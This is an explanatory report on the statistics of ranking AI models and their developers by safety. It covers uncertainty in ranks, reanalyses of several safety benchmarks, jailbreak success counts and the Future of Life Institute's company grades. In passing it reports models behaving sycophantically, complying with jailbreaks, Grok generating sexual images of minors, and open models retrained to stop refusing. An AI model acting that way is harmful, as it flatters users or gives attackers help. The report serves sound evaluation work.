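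*csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) provides free software for estimating the uncertainty in ranks and applies it to PISA's 2018 mathematics scores for 37 countries. The United Kingdom came 13th, but its true rank could be anywhere from 7th to 23rd. Twelve countries could belong in the top five. Colombia ranked last with 95% confidence. Ranks are often least certain in the middle of a table, where many scores are close together.

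A fair ranking of schools or hospitals has to adjust for differences in their pupils or patients. AI testers can avoid this adjustment by sending every model exactly the same prompts.

### Twenty models and no clear winner

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025; first published as *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*) used 25 prompts in each of ten domains of harm. Contreras discarded 24 of the 250 because the judge had marked responses to them inconsistently, which left 20 to 25 per domain. Average safety scores ranged from 86.2% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Cohere's Command R. The models differed significantly in an overall test (p = 0.04), but no pair differed significantly after Tukey's correction for multiple comparisons.

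Contreras used each model's scores in the ten domains as ten data points and treated all the variation among them as noise. But most of that variation arose because some domains were harder than others. Nearly every model did well on misinformation and badly on privacy and impersonation. Contreras therefore counted differences in domain difficulty as uncertainty about the models, so the results don't show that the 20 models are about equally safe.

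Contreras suggests that a larger evaluation would make the differences detectable. More domains would help, but more prompts in the same domains would hardly have changed this test, because chance variation between prompts contributed only about a tenth of the noise.

Every model was tested on the same ten domains, so a better analysis first subtracts each domain's average, just as a paired comparison allows for the difficulty of each prompt. The averages and standard deviations in the paper are enough to do this. The F statistic, which compares the differences between models with the noise, then rises from 1.68 to about 6.5. The table shows how large a gap between two models must be to remain statistically significant after Tukey's correction.

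| What counts as noise | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| All variation among a model's ten domain scores, as in the published analysis | about 40 points |
| The variation left after allowing for each domain's difficulty | about 21 points |
| Only the luck of which prompts the tester used in these ten domains | roughly 12 points |

The largest gap in the study was 34 points, so the published analysis could not have found a significant difference between any two models. The second row is appropriate for a claim about harms of this general kind. By that standard, each of the six leading models (83.1% to 86.2%) is safer than each of the bottom three (60.8% or less), but the six leaders cannot be distinguished from one another.

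The ranks remain very uncertain. With a 21-point limit, the method of Mogstad and colleagues places Claude Haiku 3.5 from 1st to 14th. Grok 3, which came 13th, could be anywhere from 1st to 20th. If the claim concerns only these ten domains, the 12-point limit applies, and Grok 3 could be anywhere from 7th to 19th. A prompt-by-prompt comparison would probably narrow that range further.

Contreras also ranks the domains and calls privacy and impersonation an industry-wide weakness. The differences between domains are far too large to be luck, but the comparison doesn't meet the first condition for fairness, because nothing ensured that the prompts were equally difficult in every domain. A program wrote the prompts. It had extra instructions to challenge the models on sexual content, and handwritten examples to follow for three domains.

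Contreras works at Aymara, the startup whose product generated the prompts and scored the responses. The company benefits if customers believe that models fail often and differ widely, so it does not benefit from the finding that no two models differed significantly. A human reviewer who could not see the product's scores agreed with 93% of a sample of 226.

### From one benchmark to the next

Two models may really differ on one benchmark but not on another. Gringras measured this with six models from February 2026 and four benchmarks, which test social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions) and whether a model refuses only when appropriate. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 scored responses in total.

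He summarized the results with a generalizability coefficient:

*G* = *V* / (*V* + *E*)

Here *V* is the variance of the lasting differences between models, and *E* is the variance from the particular benchmarks and scaffolds in the test. *G* ranges from 0, where the models' average scores would be useless for predicting their order on other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same kind, to 1, where the order would stay the same. Gringras found *G* = 0.25, so *E* was about three times as large as *V*. The lasting differences between models had a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, compared with about 4.5 points for the variation from benchmarks and scaffolds. He estimates that twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise *G* only to 0.51.

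This estimate is very uncertain. It uses only five models, because Gemini 3 Pro had no valid sycophancy results, and its 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.88. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises *G* to 0.58, while analyzing the data before exclusions gives 0. The study therefore gives no good reason to trust that average safety scores generalize, though it doesn't prove that they fail to. None of the four benchmarks tests whether models help with weapons or fraud, and results for those harms might generalize better or worse. Gringras also built most of the testing software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested, and asks others to repeat the work with different tools.

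Averages can mislead when one model is missing results. When the models answered directly, Gemini averaged 89.6% and Opus averaged 85.2%. But Gemini's average leaves out the sycophancy benchmark, where Opus scored 49.0% and every other model tested on it scored lower. Without that benchmark, Opus's average rises to about 94%, ahead of Gemini's.

The models also clearly differed on sycophancy, but only when used in one way. Opus resisted the user's opinion on 49.0% of 500 questions, and Llama 4 on 11.0%. Luck cannot explain a gap of 38 points on that many questions. But when a scaffold split each question into parts before the model answered, Opus fell to 32.2% and Llama 4 rose to 29.8%, and the remaining gap of 2.4 points could easily be luck.

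The ranking also reversed when the question format changed. On 70 sycophancy questions with multiple-choice answers, GPT-5.2 beat Opus by 57.1% to 42.1%. When the models answered the same questions in their own words, Opus won by 75.0% to 60.0%. Gringras used different scoring methods for the two formats, so part of the reversal may come from the scoring.

### Gaps too large to be luck

Several published differences are much too large to be due to chance, but others could be. The table shows the tests above applied to results from earlier studies.

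| Models compared | Result | Could it be luck? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 and o1 (Cisco) | Jailbreaks worked on 50 and 13 of 50 prompts | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 (Cisco) | 18 and 13 of 50 prompts | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 (Zhang) | At least 13.3% and at most 5.2% of 400 responses harmful | No |
| Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (Timm and colleagues) | 63 and 18 universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | No |
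| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 (Naik) | About 81 and 80 failures in 2,000 responses | Yes |

If every model faced the same 50 prompts, Cisco's totals are enough to settle its two comparisons. R1 failed all 50 prompts and o1 failed 13, so their results differed on 37 prompts, all in o1's favor. Claude failed five more prompts than o1. Even if Claude failed every prompt that o1 failed, their results would differ on only five prompts, all in o1's favor, which is too few to show a difference between the models.

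The gap between DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 remains under every change to the judge's instructions. After correction for the study's 15 pairwise comparisons, the chance of a gap this large between two equally safe models is about one in 1,000. All the responses were to HarmBench prompts, so the gap might not appear on another benchmark.

Many of the jailbreak combinations in the study by Timm and colleagues resemble one another, so the 1,000 combinations are equivalent to fewer than 1,000 independent trials. The gap between Grok and Gemini would still be significant if they were equivalent to only a third of that number. The two models also rank in the same order on the expert's 500 combinations. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which withstood every combination, are also clearly ahead of Gemini under these attacks.

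## Does a ranking of models rank their developers?

FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro is about two models in July 2026. A reader who concludes from it that OpenAI is ahead of Google DeepMind on safety is assuming that these models fairly represent their developers. Whether they do depends on five choices that the tester makes:

1. which of the developer's models to test;
2. which version of that model to use;
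3. whether to test it alone or with the filters that the developer puts around it;
4. whether to use the developer's own service or run downloaded weights;
5. when to run the test.

Even a single version number can cover more than one product. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that the Chinese developer MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public release of its M4 model and plans to offer them separately to a few research institutions. A test of the public M4 doesn't cover the product planned for those institutions.

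Keeping these choices fixed is hard even in a study of companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses xAI, the maker of Grok, on Grok 4.1 for external testing, Grok 4.2 for watermarking and Grok 4.3 for benchmark scores. Its evidence stops at June 3, 2026, so it judged OpenAI on GPT-5.5. The Index came out in July, and *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9. The previous edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025) stopped collecting evidence on November 8, 2025, and missed new models from four companies. Findings about policies go out of date too. The 2026 edition criticizes DeepSeek for having no safety framework, but about five months later, by Ma's account, DeepSeek published a risk management policy.

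### One developer, several models

Suppose three developers each sell three models, and a tester measures every model's failure rate exactly.

| Developer | Large model | Small model | Older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1% | 8% (newest) | 4% (most used) |
| Q | 3% (newest and most used) | 5% | 12% |
| R | 2% (newest) | 6% (most used) | 7% |

Ranking developers by their best models gives the order P, R, Q. Ranking them by their newest models gives R, Q, P; by their most used, Q, P, R; and by their weakest, R, P, Q. Each developer comes first under at least one of these rules and last under another.

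Which model should represent a developer depends on what the reader wants to know. A regulator worried about deliberate misuse should look at the worst-scoring model, since attackers can pick whichever one helps them. The most used model is a better guide to what ordinary users will see. The best-scoring model shows what the developer can achieve, but that may not help someone who is buying its small model.

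Models from one developer can differ a good deal. In the red-team study described earlier, attacks on child safety succeeded about twice as often against Anthropic's Opus 4.8 as against its Fable 5.1. But the choice of model doesn't always affect how developers rank. In Gray Swan's chemical-weapons tests, both versions of GPT-6.2 did better than Gemini 4 Neon, so OpenAI ranks above Google DeepMind whichever version is used.

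With one model per developer, as in FAR.AI's test, the data can't separate a good developer from a good model. Suppose developers' average failure rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and each developer's models vary around its average with a standard deviation of 4. If both follow a bell curve, the chance that the better of two developers also has the better result is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* = 3 / √(3² + 4²/*k*)

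and *k* is the number of models tested from each. One model apiece gives the right order about 70% of the time, even if the test measures every model perfectly. Three apiece give it 79% of the time. The two standard deviations are invented, but a tester who tried several models from each developer could estimate them.

### Before and after the safeguards

A model may give no harmful help because its safeguards work, or because it doesn't know how to help. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should report test results from both before and after adding safeguards. The earlier tests measure what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, and the later ones measure how well the safeguards hold.

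Tests with safeguards on and tests with safeguards off can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose a capable model could answer 80% of questions about making a nerve agent, but its safeguards block 99% of such requests. A less capable model could answer only 10%, and its safeguards block 80%. With safeguards on, the capable model gives useful help on 0.8% of requests and the less capable model on 2%, so the capable model looks safer. Without safeguards, the figures are 80% and 10%, so the less capable model looks safer. If some users can get around the safeguards completely, the capable model is safer only if those users send fewer than about 1.7% of the requests.

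Bowen and colleagues tested the idea on four models that are now old. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used weapons-related chemistry questions that were harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70% to 75% of them right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests that an attacker might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and each of the other three with fewer than 15%. The refusal rates of o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were similar, but o1's weights would have given a thief much more knowledge of chemistry.

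Outsiders usually need the developer's help to test a closed model without its safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI and Meta have given some outside evaluators versions with no filters and no training to refuse. Google DeepMind turned off the filters, but a model without filters may still refuse.

### Models that anyone can download

Users of an open-weight model can leave out the filters themselves and retrain the model to stop refusing, as the makers of the "abliterated" models did. This is the reason to test open models without filters, as Artificial Analysis does. The results are less relevant to people who use the same model through a company's chatbot, where the filters are still in place.

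A company can release the weights of some models and keep others closed. Of the nine companies in the Index, all except Anthropic have released the weights of at least one model. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have released the weights of their leading models, without safeguards that resist tampering. Alibaba keeps its leading Qwen model closed but lets anyone download others. If a tester ranks Alibaba by its closed model, the ranking leaves out the models that people can modify for misuse.

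Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models did worst in a comparison of how leading models behave as agents. A gap like that could come from weaker safety training, missing filters, or both, and developers would have to fix each in a different way.

Mistral, a French company that finished last in the 2026 Index, told Axios that the Index's approach penalizes open models. It said that businesses decide how to adapt and deploy its models and can build in the controls they need. This is a fair objection when judging the safety of a bank's chatbot, because a test of the bare model leaves out any filters the bank has added. It doesn't apply to attackers, who won't add filters. Mistral also argued that it is risky to let a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone, and that open models are a check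 on their power. That may be a good reason to release weights, but it doesn't show that the released model resists misuse.

Openness also doesn't seem to be the main reason for Mistral's place. One of the 37 indicators, on whether users can remove safeguards by retraining, clearly counts against open weights. Another, on privacy, counts in their favor because people can run the model on their own machines. Z.ai and DeepSeek also release the weights of their leading models, and both beat Mistral in the overall ranking and on all four of the Index's benchmarks. Mistral may have trained its model to refuse less because it expects customers to add their own controls. If so, its low scores partly reflect a deliberate product decision, but attackers still get a more compliant model.

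### Grading companies directly

The Index is the main attempt to rate developers directly rather than through their models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence from public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies from A to F against fixed standards, each in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each of six domains and then averaged the domain grades.

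| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
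| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Much of this evidence is about company practices that no test prompt can reveal. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. No company had run a controlled experiment on how much its flagship model would help people cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after the company had been using the model widely in-house for some time. Such practices will affect future models, which no test of a current model can cover.

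Given the reviewers' grades, the top three companies would rank above the other six under any choice of weights, because each of the three has a higher grade than each of the six in every domain. The order lower down is much less secure. Z.ai ranks above Alibaba by 0.01, even though Alibaba's letter grades are at least as good in every domain and better in governance. The difference comes from decimals that the letter grades don't show. If all seven reviewers graded a domain, raising one of their grades by a single step would add about 0.007 to a company's overall score, so two such increases could have put Alibaba ahead.

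The failing grades also depend on a cutoff. The institute appears to round down, so xAI's 0.65, just short of the 0.7 needed for a D-, is an F. OpenAI's 2.28 is also just short of a C+, although the report's text lists its grade as a C+.

The existential safety domain covers companies' plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The highest grade in the table was a D+, and six companies got an F, another floor effect. Reviewers wrote that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored higher mainly because of their research and their support for outside researchers. Meta and Mistral both got an F, although reviewers noted that Meta had begun to engage with the risks while Mistral's leaders played them down.

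### Disclosure and judgment

A low grade can mean poor practice or poor disclosure, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell which. It also can't verify what companies say about themselves and has to assume that official reports are true.

The five companies that answered the survey hold the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with rank, this would happen by chance once in 126 times. Answering affects the ranking partly because it is itself one of the 37 indicators and the answers serve as evidence for others. Companies with good practices may also be more willing to describe them. xAI skipped the survey for the first time and fell from fourth place to seventh. It is impossible to say how much of that fall came from skipping the survey, because the institute also added indicators on safety incidents and military use in this edition, and reviewers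 criticized xAI over reports that Grok had generated sexual images of minors on a large scale.

Reviewers could weight the indicators in a domain as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe, and a critic could reasonably call that a political position. A panel with other views might have graded every company more gently, but the top three would probably have been the same because they lead in every domain.

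### Company grades and benchmark scores

The Index includes four sets of benchmark results, so its ranking can be compared with one based only on how models behave. Scores run from 0 to 1. Higher is better on every benchmark except the last, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), where lower is better.

| Company and model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
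| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | not available | not available | not available | not available |
| Z.ai, GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3.6 Max | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral, Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

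HELM Safety and the Index rank 21 of the 28 pairs of scored companies in the same order. Alibaba accounts for four of the six disagreements because it ranks first on HELM Safety and sixth in the Index. Z.ai ranks first on AIR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse requests that break regulations or company policies, and fifth in the Index. Mistral ranks last in all of them. One of the figures for Gemini must be wrong, because its printed AIR-Bench average is lower than all four scores it averages.

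The two orders can differ without either being mistaken. The benchmarks are four of the nine indicators in one of the six domains, so they would make up about 7% of a company's overall score if reviewers weighted those nine equally. Grok ties with Gemini on HELM Safety, but xAI got an F for current harms and Google DeepMind a C, largely because of Grok's reported behavior in real use.

FAR.AI's jailbreak test fits the Index's order for the four developers it covered. Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first, followed by Google DeepMind and then xAI. But a random order of the four would fit that result one time in 12, so the agreement is only weak evidence that company grades predict resistance to jailbreaks.

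### No failure found, or no test published

Meta's row has no benchmark scores, so unlike a row of clean results, it puts no upper bound on the failure rate.

Missing safety results are very common. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It found a published safety result that could be matched to the specific model for 31 of them (3.6%), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine had such a result by launch. The firm found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

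These figures measure only what has been published, and companies may have run many more tests in private. Chinese providers use the national standard described earlier to meet their legal duty to assess their services, so unpublished results probably exist for many models. Some outside results are public but can't be used for ranking. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests in which CAICT, a Chinese research institute, found serious risks in Chinese models but mostly did not say which models had them.

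The SemiAnalysis count includes no American companies, so it can't show that Chinese developers publish less than American ones. It also counts releases, about 95 per company, and many of these were presumably minor variants. Results are missing outside China too. Of 30 AI agents built mainly in the United States and China, only four had their own published safety and evaluation document, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

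A developer that chooses what to publish can make an ordinary record look perfect. In the running example, if the developer of a model with a true failure rate of 1% published only the passes, readers would typically see four or five passes and no failures. Counting the blanks as passes would reward that developer for hiding its failures, but counting them as fails would penalize developers that hadn't run those tests. It is safer to give a range. A model with eight passes, one fail and three blanks has between eight and 11 passes, so readers can't tell whether it beats a rival with nine.

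The Index doesn't treat missing information consistently. When a company publishes nothing about retraining or releasing its leading model, the institute assumes that outsiders can't do either, which favors the company. In risk assessment, companies with little to show mostly got an F. On governance, some reviewers found too little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

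An average can hide missing results. Gemini scored 0.00 on one of HELM Safety's five tests, a multiple-choice test of social bias on which guessing would get about a third of the answers right. The scorer probably couldn't read its answers. The printed average of 0.87 leaves that test out. Including the zero would lower the average to 0.70 and move Gemini from joint fourth to seventh of eight. On the CAIS benchmarks, where lower is better, Alibaba's Qwen averages 56.3 and Gemini 57.7. But Qwen has no result for attacks on agents, a test on which most models did badly. On the five tests that both models took, Gemini is slightly ahead, with an average of 55.6.
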